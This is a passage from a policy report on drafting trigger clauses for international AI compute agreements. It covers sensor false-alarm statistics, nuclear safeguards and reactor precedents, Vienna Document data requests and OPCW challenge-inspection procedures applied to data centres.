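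A detector of undeclared work handles new training methods better, since it does not rely on recognising training. But it becomes less reliable if the agreement lets B carry out small amounts of further training, because the recordings of permitted work must then include some. In Kimpson's experiment, once ordinary training made up 7% of the recordings from which the detector learned, it no longer detected a separate run of the same kind. B could therefore use a permission for small jobs to hide a large one. To prevent this, the drafter could confine permitted training to separate sites with their own monitoring, or make every permitted run subject to re-checking.

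## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

Any of these anomalies will sometimes appear at a site where nobody has broken a rule. How often that happens depends largely on the threshold, which in the sample clause for B's data centre is the power margin. If the margin is 1 megawatt, extra cooling on a hot afternoon could oblige B to hand over its records. If it is 25 megawatts, B could hide a large training run within it.

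To choose a threshold, a drafter needs to know the probability that a test meets the trigger when there is no breach (the false-alarm rate) and when there is one (the detection probability). The base rate, which is the share of all tests in which there is a breach to find, matters just as much. If breaches are rare, nearly all the alarms can be false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which people often take to mean that 99 alarms in 100 are real.

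### One sensor or three

Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites and tests each of them weekly, which makes 10,400 tests a year. There is one real breach a year, and it shows up in a single test. The sensor catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other tests. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

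Here *b* is 1 in 10,400. The sensor raises about 104 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a year, so about 1 alarm in 117 is real.

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold, but it is expensive. If the readings follow a bell curve, a threshold high enough to leave only three false alarms a year would cut the detection probability from 90% to about 57%. It is better to install three independent sensors and require any two of them to agree. The formulas are then

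detection probability = 3*d*²(1 − *d*) + *d*³ = 0.972

false-alarm rate = 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ ≈ 0.0003.

In each formula, the first term covers cases where exactly two sensors raise an alarm, and the second covers cases where all three do. False alarms are rare enough that two sensors seldom raise them in the same week, but both usually detect a real breach.

| Rule | Breaches detected | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
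|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 104 | 0.9% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 309 | 0.3% |
| Two of three | 97% | 3 | 24% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more than a quarter of breaches, and B could disable the trigger by disabling one sensor. The two-of-three rule still works if one sensor fails silently, although the other two must then both detect the breach.

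These results depend heavily on the guess of one breach a year. If a breach happens only once every ten years, about 1 alarm in 33 is real under the two-of-three rule. An agreement that deters cheating therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, so the secretariat should not treat a long series of false alarms as proof that its sensors are bad.

The number of false alarms also depends on the number of tests. The simulated test of data-centre power described earlier raised false alarms in 1% of five-minute records. If each record counted as a test, 200 sites would produce about 210,000 false alarms a year. A clause should therefore limit false alarms per site per year, whatever the rate per test. It could also require an alarm in two successive weeks, since most breaches would last long enough to appear in several tests, but the extra week would take up 12% of a 60-day run.

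### Errors that sensors share

The two-of-three calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Three meters on the same power supply will all misread during the same power cut. If *c* is the probability that a common cause sets off all three in a given test, and *g* is the probability that one sensor raises a false alarm for its own reasons, then

false-alarm rate ≈ *c* + 3*g*².

Suppose each sensor still raises false alarms in 1% of tests, but a tenth of these have a common cause. The two-of-three rule then gives about 13 false alarms a year instead of 3, and only 1 alarm in 14 is real. If half of each sensor's false alarms have a common cause, the rule gives about 53 a year, and the extra sensors are of little benefit.

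If all the sensors at all 200 sites run the same software, one faulty firmware update could produce 200 false alarms at once, as many as independent sensors would produce in about 65 years. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring sensors from different manufacturers, with separate power supplies, and by allowing each site to update only one sensor at a time.

Sensors can also all miss the same thing. A battery that smooths the power supply could hide a training run from three power meters as easily as from one. The detection probability would then stay at 90% or fall well below it. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as power, network traffic and the chips' own logs, is therefore safer.

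No combination of sensors can rule out an innocent explanation. If B forgot to declare a climate simulation, the power meter, traffic recorder and logs may all correctly indicate undeclared work.

### How nuclear inspectors set alarm limits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with this problem for decades. It checks whether states have diverted nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, and the material accounts rarely balance exactly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the work of an advisory group, which said inspectors needed to put numbers on four things: how much material matters, how quickly they must detect a loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm.

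The glossary that the IAEA (2022) publishes defines material unaccounted for as

(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

A plant that handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, should find no difference between its recorded and measured stock, and any difference calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powders and liquids should expect some difference, because its scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. The expected uncertainty is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel.

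Inspectors estimate the standard deviation of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from measurement error alone. They typically set the alarm limits at two or three standard deviations either side of zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honestly run plant will fall outside the narrower limits about 4.6% of the time and outside the wider ones 0.3% of the time. The glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability. The IAEA's 2001 edition put the usual figure at 5% or less, to reduce the number of false leads inspectors had to investigate. It set a "high" detection probability at 90% and a "low" one at 20%.

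An AI agreement would have to track both items that can be counted, such as chips, and quantities that have to be measured, such as electricity and computing time. For chips, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that data centres could submit hardware inventories modelled on the lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. It rates the idea as hard to carry out for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. A technical secretariat could be that body. With these inventories, the threshold for missing chips could be zero. The thresholds for electricity and computing time, like those for nuclear material in powder or liquid form, have to allow for measurement error.

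At a large plant, that allowance can make the alarm almost useless. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was built to separate plutonium. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect was

3.29 × relative measurement error × plutonium processed between stocktakes.

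The 3.29 comes from requiring a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% detection. The alarm limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms to 5%, and a loss has to be another 1.645 above the limit for inspectors to catch it 95% of the time. With a measurement error of 1% and one stocktake a year, the smallest loss that met both requirements was 246 kilograms. On the same assumptions, a loss of 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, would set off the alarm only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

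The same thing can happen if a clause sets its power margin as a percentage. A 10% margin allows 4 megawatts of unexplained power at B's 40-megawatt site, but 100 megawatts at a one-gigawatt campus, which is more than enough to power two data centres the size of B's. A drafter should start from the largest hidden run that the parties can tolerate and work back to the margin. If the meters at a large site are too imprecise for that margin, the parties need to meter it in smaller sections or use other monitoring.

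Setting an alarm limit also does not ensure that anyone resolves the alarm. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the measurements were too imprecise to rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. According to Lyman, the operator agreed to shut down and recover the material only after a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator spent $100 million on the work, and more than two years passed before the unaccounted-for amount fell below 10 kilograms.

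### How reactors avoid needless shutdowns

Nuclear reactors provide a precedent for automatic halts. If a reactor's sensors detect dangerous conditions, its protection system shuts it down without waiting for an operator. The system usually has three or four channels, each a sensor with its own electronics, and at least two must detect the danger to trigger a shutdown. This keeps one faulty sensor from shutting down the reactor.

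*Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012) examined 383 reactor shutdowns in the United States between January 2007 and July 2012, and identified 96 that a better system or process might have prevented. The protection system caused 16 of these, and the controls for the reactors' water supply caused 26. With about 100 reactors, 16 shutdowns in five and a half years amount to roughly one per reactor every 35 years. That is a good record, but 15 of the 16 happened during testing or maintenance.

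False shutdowns are more likely during testing, because staff often put a channel into its alarm position while they test it. If a reactor shuts down when two of its four channels are in alarm, an alarm from any one of the other three is then enough. This happened at the Braidwood plant in Illinois in 2009, when one channel briefly gave a false signal while another was under test. At the River Bend plant in Louisiana, heat damage to some wiring, probably caused by a screw that somebody had failed to tighten when the plant was built, had put half of the shutdown logic into its alarm state, and nobody had noticed. A routine test then put the other half into alarm. At Duane Arnold in Iowa, a technician did not fully close one valve, and two channels signaled low water at the same time.

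An AI agreement would face the same problem whenever an engineer serviced a sensor. Suppose each of the three sensors at a site is out of service for one week a year and counts as an alarm during that week. In the 200-site example, these weeks are only 6% of the tests but would add about 12 false alarms a year to the other 3. If the sensor counts as silent, both remaining sensors have to raise an alarm. False alarms become very rare, but the detection probability falls to 81% during the outage, and B might time a breach for that week.

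Many reactor operators choose the silent setting, called a bypass, for a limited time. An AI agreement could allow the same during announced maintenance if the secretariat chose the dates, and B could keep its records for that week ready for checking. Quinn and colleagues also suggest an automatic warning when one channel is already in its alarm state, so that staff can repair it before they test another. The secretariat could use a similar warning.

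The comparison with reactors has limits, because a reactor's owner wants the protection system to work, whereas a state that is breaking an agreement wants it to fail. Reactors also have to shut down within seconds of a real emergency, but a data centre rarely presents a danger that urgent, so there is usually time to check the records before stopping anything.

### Matching the false-alarm rate to the obligation

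The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each one costs. Let *G* be the benefit of imposing an obligation on a state that has broken the agreement, and *C* the cost of imposing it on one that has not. The obligation is worthwhile if

*G* ÷ *C* > false alarms ÷ real alarms.

With one sensor, there are about 115 false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a request for job records, which might take an operator a day's work and reveal little. The average site would receive one false request about every two years. Inspections are more burdensome, and if two states had 100 sites each, the single-sensor rule would cause about 52 needless inspections a year in each state, far above the cap of 20 in the 2025 draft. Halts would be worse still, because two data centres a week across the two states would have to stop work for no reason.

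Under the two-of-three rule, there are about 3 false alarms for every real one, which makes an inspection much easier to justify. A halt might still be too disruptive. A drafter can set a different threshold for each obligation. An alarm from one sensor could trigger an obligation to share data, and an alarm from two could trigger an inspection if the data do not explain the alarm. A halt could require stronger evidence.

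Checking records before inspecting can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the records clear up 95% of the false alarms but also let a guilty state explain away 10% of the real ones. Combined with the two-of-three rule, this check would leave about one false alarm every six years, and about 85% of the remaining alarms would be real. These figures are optimistic, because B writes its own records and may have prepared a false explanation before starting the run. But even a much less effective check would prevent many inspections of innocent sites.

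American rules for plants that hold weapons-usable uranium or plutonium already require a staged response to alarms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 74.57 Alarm resolution*, a plant must find the cause of an alarm within an approved time. If it does not, it must normally telephone the regulator within 24 hours. If the estimated sudden loss exceeds five "formula kilograms", a weighted measure of the material, the plant must also suspend the related processing until it has completed its planned checks. A continuous process may keep running for up to 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records, and a plant need not suspend work if doing so would make the alarm harder to resolve.

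This is close to a complete trigger clause. The parties to an AI agreement could copy the 24 hours allowed for finding clerical errors, which would protect B from a halt over a typing mistake. They could also copy the exception, since switching off a cluster might erase evidence of what it was computing. But unlike an international secretariat, the American regulator licenses the plants and can punish them under domestic law.

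Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detecting a theft. People put up with stricter airport screening after the attacks of September 2001, and Lyman thinks the nuclear industry should do the same. The argument is strong for checks that cause little disruption, but weaker where an alarm leads to something like the work at Tokai, because dismantling a plant can take an operator years, while setting off a metal detector delays a passenger by a few minutes. False alarms about theft may also reveal other problems. In 2005, accounting staff at the Thorp plant in Britain noticed a discrepancy caused by a leak containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The leak had begun eight months earlier, and no other system had given warning of it.

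### Whether to publish the threshold

If B knows the threshold, it can install its own meter, notice when it is approaching the limit, and report the cause before a reading meets the trigger. It can also check that the secretariat is treating it the same as A. If the threshold were secret, B would have to take the secretariat's word that a reading had met the trigger.

But if the threshold is public, a cheat can stay just below it, and even a margin that seems small to an electrical engineer could permit a serious breach. If the margin at B's site is 10%, B can draw almost 4 megawatts for secret work. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for about 2,900 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, they would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about four days.

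In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA publishes the amount of plutonium it considers significant, 8 kilograms, but keeps its detailed plan for inspecting each state internal. The United States publishes more detail in the Code of Federal Regulations, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires tests with at least a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of five formula kilograms, within three working days for the most sensitive material. For stored items, the NRC requires at least a 99% chance of detecting losses of the same total size, but allows 30 or 60 days.

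An AI agreement could similarly publish the thresholds that create obligations, the method of calculation and the tolerated false-alarm rate, while keeping secret which records the secretariat will check and when. B would then know exactly what its obligations were, but not whether anyone would examine a particular night's work. The checks could not impose extra obligations based on a secret threshold, but they would make it riskier to stay just below the public one.

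The agreement could also set a limit on the total over time. IAEA inspectors add up unaccounted material over several accounting periods to detect protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts that together reach a significant quantity. The same method would work for electricity. Suppose B's hidden work adds half a standard deviation to its reading every week. A weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch it only about 3% of the time. After *n* weeks, the hidden total is *n* times as large, but the standard deviation of the total is only the square root of *n* times as large, because random errors partly cancel. After a year, a test of the total would catch B about 90% of the time with the same false-alarm rate.

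A year is longer than almost any training run, so the cumulative limit cannot replace the weekly one. The cumulative limit also works only if the errors are random. A meter that reads slightly high every week has what the IAEA calls a systematic error, which repeated measurement does not reduce. The total would rise just as if B were cheating, so an honest state would eventually set off the alarm. The secretariat would have to recalibrate the meters regularly, and B should be able to demand a recalibration before a cumulative alarm leads to anything more than a request for data.

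## Requiring data as the first response

A request for data is the mildest response a trigger can set off, so it should normally come first. B's data centre keeps running while the operator copies its records, so a false alarm does not interrupt its work. The records may also settle the matter within days. If the extra 30 megawatts went to a climate simulation that somebody forgot to report, the job should appear in the logs. But B cannot take back information once A has it, so the clause has to specify what data B hands over, in how much detail, and to whom.

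### What B would hand over

The table shows a possible list for the data centre. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Data | Recipient | Deadline | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings for the period | Secretariat | 24 hours after the trigger | How large the excess was and how long it lasted |
| Chip inventory, including failed and removed chips | Secretariat | 24 hours after the trigger | How many chips could have been working |
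| Usage log, with the start, end, type and number of chips for each job | Secretariat | 48 hours after the trigger | Which jobs explain the excess |
| Programs, inputs and outputs for a sample of the work | A secure facility that reports only whether the results match | 24 hours after the secretariat picks the sample | Whether the log is true |

The power readings and the inventory should already exist, so a day is enough to provide them. The sample comes last because the secretariat needs the log to choose from, and B should not know in advance which jobs the secretariat will pick. B should also have to stop deleting records as soon as the trigger is met. The traffic-recording design by Cankaya and colleagues similarly has the operator store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires.

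The clause also has to define an adequate answer as precisely as it defines the trigger. An answer could count as adequate if it arrives on time, covers every hour of the period, accounts for the power within the agreed margin, and matches the results when the facility re-runs the sample.

The power check is simple arithmetic. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 70 megawatts would supply about 50,000 chips, and the unexplained 30 megawatts would supply about 21,400 of them. If the excess lasted ten hours, B would have to account for 214,000 chip-hours. If the log shows a climate simulation that ran on 20,000 chips for the whole ten hours, that explains 200,000 chip-hours and leaves 14,000, or about 2 megawatts over the period. B passes because this is within the margin of 4 megawatts.

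Passing shows only that B's account is possible. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work really ran. B could have invented the climate simulation and spent the electricity on training, which is why the secretariat needs the sample. If it picks *k* pieces of work at random, in proportion to chip time, and a share *p* of the chip time is falsely described, then

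probability of picking at least one false piece = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If B invented a job to cover the whole excess, that job would make up 43% of the chip time, and ten samples would include part of it 99.6% of the time. But if B misdescribed only 1% of the chip time, ten samples would include a false piece only about 10% of the time, and the secretariat would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of including one. These figures also assume that re-running a false piece always exposes it.

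If B passes all four tests, the secretariat can close the matter and tell the other parties only that the records explained the alarm. If B fails any of them, the next obligation applies.

### The 48-hour rule in the Vienna Document

European states already have a procedure of this kind for troop movements. The Vienna Document is a set of military transparency measures agreed by the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. It is politically but not legally binding. Its chapter on risk reduction covers "unusual and unscheduled" military activities outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. The procedure is the same in the 1999 edition (CVCE, 2005) and the current edition, from 2011.

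A worried state sends a request that gives the reason for its concern. The other state must reply within 48 hours, answering the questions and adding any other information that would dispel the concern. If the first state is not satisfied, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. Either side can then ask for a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours. There, the states assess the situation and may recommend measures, including a halt to the activity. The document also encourages states to invite others to visit the area, but leaves the arrangements to the host.

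The three deadlines add up to six days. By contrast, when a state asks about another's annual report on its defence plans, the document requires the other state only to make "every effort" to answer fully and promptly.

Ukraine used the risk-reduction procedure against Russia in April 2021. According to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*, Ukraine's envoy later said Russia had never followed the resulting recommendations. By February 2022, Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near the border, and Ukraine used the procedure again.

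- **11 February.** Ukraine sent its request. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* lists what it wanted to know, including the purpose, exact location and end date of the activity, and the units and equipment involved.
- **13 February.** The deadline passed, and Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* reported that Ukraine had called a meeting. Russia's reply arrived eight hours late and did not engage with the substance, according to FCDO's *Foreign Secretary statement on Russia's failure to turn up*, issued by the British foreign ministry.
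- **14 February.** Russia announced that it would not attend. Its explanation, reprinted in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*, was that it was doing nothing "unusual" near Ukraine, so the procedure did not apply. It accused Ukraine of unusual military activity instead.
- **15 February.** The meeting went ahead without Russia. Ukraine later said that 44 states had taken part.
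- **16 February.** Ukraine asked for a meeting of all participating states, as Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reported. According to TASS, Russia said that it would stay away from any such meeting and objected to decisions being made there.
- **18 February.** The states met for just over two hours. The record, OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), shows that delegations urged Russia to disclose its troop numbers, give a date for their return and host a visit. The United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January.
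- **24 February.** Russia invaded.

Ukraine went through the whole procedure in a week, and after little more than two days it was clear that Russia would not provide the data. The INF dispute took years to reach that point. But the procedure did not stop the invasion, and its last step could produce only recommendations. It is also unclear how much the other states learned from Russia's refusal, since they could already see the troops.

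Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should draw on the document when they design transparency measures for military AI. A trigger clause could copy the document's 48-hour deadline, but it should not rely on a word like "unusual". Sweden told the meeting on 18 February that a state receiving a request does not get to judge whether the concern is justified. That seems a fair reading of the text, but Russia could still dispute it. B would find it harder to dispute a reading of 70 megawatts from a meter both states had installed.

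The clause should also list the data a state must provide, because a state can attend talks and say very little. In the same week, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia used the procedure to ask about military activities in Belarus, which was holding a joint exercise with Russia. Belarus took part in the talks, but according to the OSCE record, the European Union complained that Belarus gave too little information about the numbers, size and scope of the activities. The Vienna Document requires a state to answer questions, but has no standard list of data that every reply must contain.

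Disclosure may work better for data centres than for armies. Ukraine needed to know what Russia intended to do with its troops, and no record could have proved that. The secretariat would ask what B's chips did on a particular night, which logs and re-runs can help establish. The two requests in February 2022 are good evidence that a short deadline exposes a refusal quickly. But neither request cleared up the suspicion, so they provide no evidence that disclosure clears an innocent state.

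### How disclosure leaks secrets

Replies under the Vienna Document go to all participating states. B would be unlikely to share its usage log that widely, because the log shows how many chips each project gets and when. Sending the log only to the secretariat reduces the risk, but A's nationals may work there, and A's intelligence agencies may try to hack its computers.

Daley argued in August 2026 that this problem will get worse as analysis improves. Daley starts from the tradeoff between transparency and security, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used to explain why arms control is so rare, and adds that the AI systems that help detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An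 analyst could combine these with satellite images, hiring data and scientific publications. B also has to consider what A could learn from the same data in ten years with better tools.

Daley describes a feedback loop in which states that fear espionage restrict the data they provide, leaving more doubt about whether they are complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

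The worry is realistic for power readings. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which observers worked out an AI model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sensor close enough to the chip to identify hidden training might therefore also reveal something about B's models. The clause can reduce this risk by limiting how detailed the readings are. Kimpson's probe on a single chip took about 200,000 readings a second, while the test that looks for the rhythm of training in a whole data centre needs two a second. To compare a site's total power with its declared work, the secretariat might need only one average every 15 minutes.

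Daley's argument is strongest for detailed, continuous data and weaker for a trigger clause that only occasionally requires an answer to a narrow question. If B answers only "yes" or "no", A learns at most that one answer on top of what it already knows, however good its analysis is. In the earlier example with one sensor per site, an innocent site would have to answer about once every two years. The timing of an alarm can also reveal information, and a rival that could set off alarms on purpose would get more answers.

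Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". The agreement should make it possible, technically and institutionally, to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before the system is used, the technical body should test how much information the system leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The body should also limit how long anyone keeps the data.

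A limit on storage is hard to enforce, since B cannot confirm that nobody made a copy. B's secrets are safer if the detailed records never leave its building. The usage log in the table could stay in a sealed archive there, and the secretariat could receive only the total chip-hours for each type of work, with the right to have individual entries checked. The secretariat would then depend more on those checks.

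Daley does not claim this would fully work. A recent study mentioned in the article measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. It is still conjecture that the same could be done for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Two technologies could let B answer a narrow question without showing anyone the log. With the first, attestation, a chip signs a statement about the program it is running, using a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Suppose the two states agree on a small program that reads the log and reports only whether any job exceeded the compute threshold. B runs it on such a chip, and the secretariat receives the answer with a signed fingerprint of the program. The secretariat can then confirm that the agreed program produced the answer without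 seeing the log.

The chip has to run the program in a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot read or alter. Nvidia's H100 already has one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nonetheless concludes that the technology needs more research before governments can rely on it for this purpose. It cites an assessment that detailed checks of AI workloads are not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting closer.

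Attestation also requires both states to trust the chip. A has to believe that B has not extracted the key, even though B can keep the chip in a laboratory for months, and B has to believe that the manufacturer left no back door. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique for checking chips for hidden functions gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

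The second technology is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B would first give the secretariat a hash of its log, so that B could not change the log later without the secretariat noticing. B would then prove that the jobs in the hashed log add up to the site's total chip-hours and that none exceeds the threshold. Because the assurance is mathematical, the secretariat does not have to trust B's chips to produce an honest proof.

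But such a proof covers only what is in the log. If B invented the climate simulation, it could produce a valid proof about a false log. The secretariat would still need the power readings, traffic records and re-run sample to check the log against what the chips did.

Kimpson and colleagues mention other weaknesses. Researchers have found that operators can easily use a "hollow" model to pass zero-knowledge proofs meant to show that they ran a real one. Methods for proving how a model was trained depend on the operator's cooperation. The second weakness matters less in a trigger clause, because B would be obliged to cooperate and everyone would see if it did not.

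A computer must also be able to answer the question from the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses claims that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, and cites earlier work showing limits on how quickly anyone can verify computations that rely on such sources. A proof can answer whether any job exceeded 10^24 operations if the log records the operations, but not whether a model is dangerous, because somebody has to test the model and interpret the results.

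Other designs would let B check what leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues propose running the line that carries hashes to the verifier through a passive optical splitter, which gives the operator a copy of every signal. B can therefore confirm that only the hashes got out, without trusting A's electronics. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

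*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a software system that could be useful in the facility that re-runs B's work. Before sending any data out, the system must record what it is sending and to whom, and it must not send the data if it cannot make the record. The owner of the data can later ask for the records and detect whether anyone has altered or deleted them. The system is meant for customers of AI services, but B is in a similar position when it hands its programs to a facility it does not control. It would not protect B against an employee who memorised something or photographed a screen.

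The best experimental evidence for a narrow answer comes from Kimpson's current sensor, which reports whether a chip's activity matches the declared work. The sensor depends on recordings of permitted work, which is a weakness even if B does not tamper with them. In one test, recordings of an idle chip were used to set the alarm level but not to teach the detector what was normal. The detector then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training that it had caught with complete recordings, and it raised no alarms on declared work.

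Kimpson exposed this fault by giving the detector recordings of known training. The working version flagged all of them, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. The secretariat should therefore run such a test before it accepts a match as clearing B. This test would not catch every problem, because some detectors that an operator had corrupted still recognised ordinary training but missed hidden training.

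Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify AI agreements while protecting secrets, but that the technical methods could probably be evaded until research advanced substantially. The 2026 results are progress on individual parts, such as the sensor. The parties could start with cruder methods, such as inventories, coarse power averages and re-runs on computers that both sides have examined. If the clause specifies the questions B must answer and the standard of proof but leaves the methods to a technical annex, the secretariat can adopt attestations or zero-knowledge proofs once they pass joint tests, without reopening the agreement.

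## Requiring an inspection and deciding who can block it

If B's records do not explain the extra 30 megawatts, B must then admit inspectors. The drafter has to decide who can start an inspection and who can stop one. Treaties that allow inspections on suspicion usually let any member request one, and differ mainly in how easily the other members can block it.

Suppose the agreement has a council of 15 members, including B. Six of them want inspectors to visit B's data centre, B and three friendly states oppose the visit, and the other five abstain to avoid offending anyone. If the council needs consensus to approve an inspection, B can stop it alone. If a majority of members must approve, the inspection needs eight votes and gets six, so it fails even though only four members oppose it. If the inspection goes ahead unless a majority votes to block it, B needs eight votes and has four, so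 the inspectors go in. They also go in if the agreement does not provide for a vote.

The five members who abstain decide the outcome of a majority vote. Their abstentions help B if a majority must approve the inspection, and help the inspectors if a majority is needed to block it. Governments with no stake in a dispute often prefer to stay out of it, so whether the vote is to approve or to block may matter more than the exact number of votes required.

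The choice between requiring a vote to approve an inspection and requiring a vote to block it matters even more in a very small council. Under the 2025 draft, the council starts with two members and decides by consensus. Letting a majority approve inspections would change nothing, because a majority of two is two. If inspections went ahead unless the council voted to block them, a complaining state would get its inspection, since it would not vote to cancel its own request.

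### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

The best-known provision for blocking an inspection by vote is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. The OPCW has a technical secretariat, led by a director-general, and an Executive Council of 41 member states.

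The accusing state sends its request to the council and the director-general at the same time. It must describe the suspected breach and provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, but must then mark the site on a diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second if possible. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, so the accusing state has to know fairly precisely where to look.

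The council then has 12 hours to cancel the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and three quarters of all its members must agree, which takes 31 votes. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. If both have seats on the council, 39 members can vote, and nine of them can prevent the cancellation by abstaining or staying away. The secretariat keeps preparing in the meantime, because the council's deliberations must not delay the inspection.

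An annex, printed in the same website's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the remaining deadlines. Most run from the moment the inspectors reach the point of entry, which would usually be an airport.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The director-general acknowledges it |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The council can cancel the inspection |
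| At least 12 hours before arrival | The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| Arrival | The inspectors present their mandate |
| By 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| By 36 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| By 108 hours | The inspectors get inside |
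| Up to 84 hours after access | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

If the inspectors land 12 hours after the notice and the state uses all the time it has, they get inside after five days, or 8% of a 60-day training run. The state must open most declared sites sooner. The inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before they enter may last no more than three hours. That makes 39 hours from the notice, which is close to the two days assumed earlier for a trigger clause. But 12 hours is the minimum notice, and the annex sets no deadline for the inspectors' arrival beyond requiring them to come as quickly as possible.

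A dispute over the perimeter, the line around the area the inspectors may examine, can take up much of the five days. The accused state may reject the accuser's line and draw its own, but its line must enclose the whole of the area originally requested. The two sides can argue at the site for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the accused state's line becomes final. The state must still give access within the smaller area originally requested, so it gains only time.

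Inspectors watch the exits while the argument goes on. They may examine vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their personal cars. This leaves a large gap if the site is a data centre, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. B could also send the model out over the network. The 2025 draft allows officials to inspect people as well as vehicles, but a drafter should also require B to record all traffic on the external cables from the moment of the notice.

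The 84 hours would probably be enough to check B's hardware. Fifty thousand chips, at eight to a server, fill 6,250 servers. If checking one server's serial numbers and cables took two minutes, ten inspectors could check every server in about 21 hours each. Repeating part of B's declared work could take much longer.

The reports come more slowly. Inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base, and the accused state may not see a draft of the final report until 20 days after the inspection. By then, a third of a 60-day run could have passed. An AI agreement would do better to require inspectors to say within a day or two whether they can explain the anomaly, and to submit the full report later.

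### Managed access in a data centre

The convention requires the accused state to allow "the greatest degree of access", but lets it protect national security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists. It may also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

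In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant to the accusation. It could lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods and keep no irrelevant material. Their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so the other members will learn if the state hid a lot, even if nobody can prove a breach.

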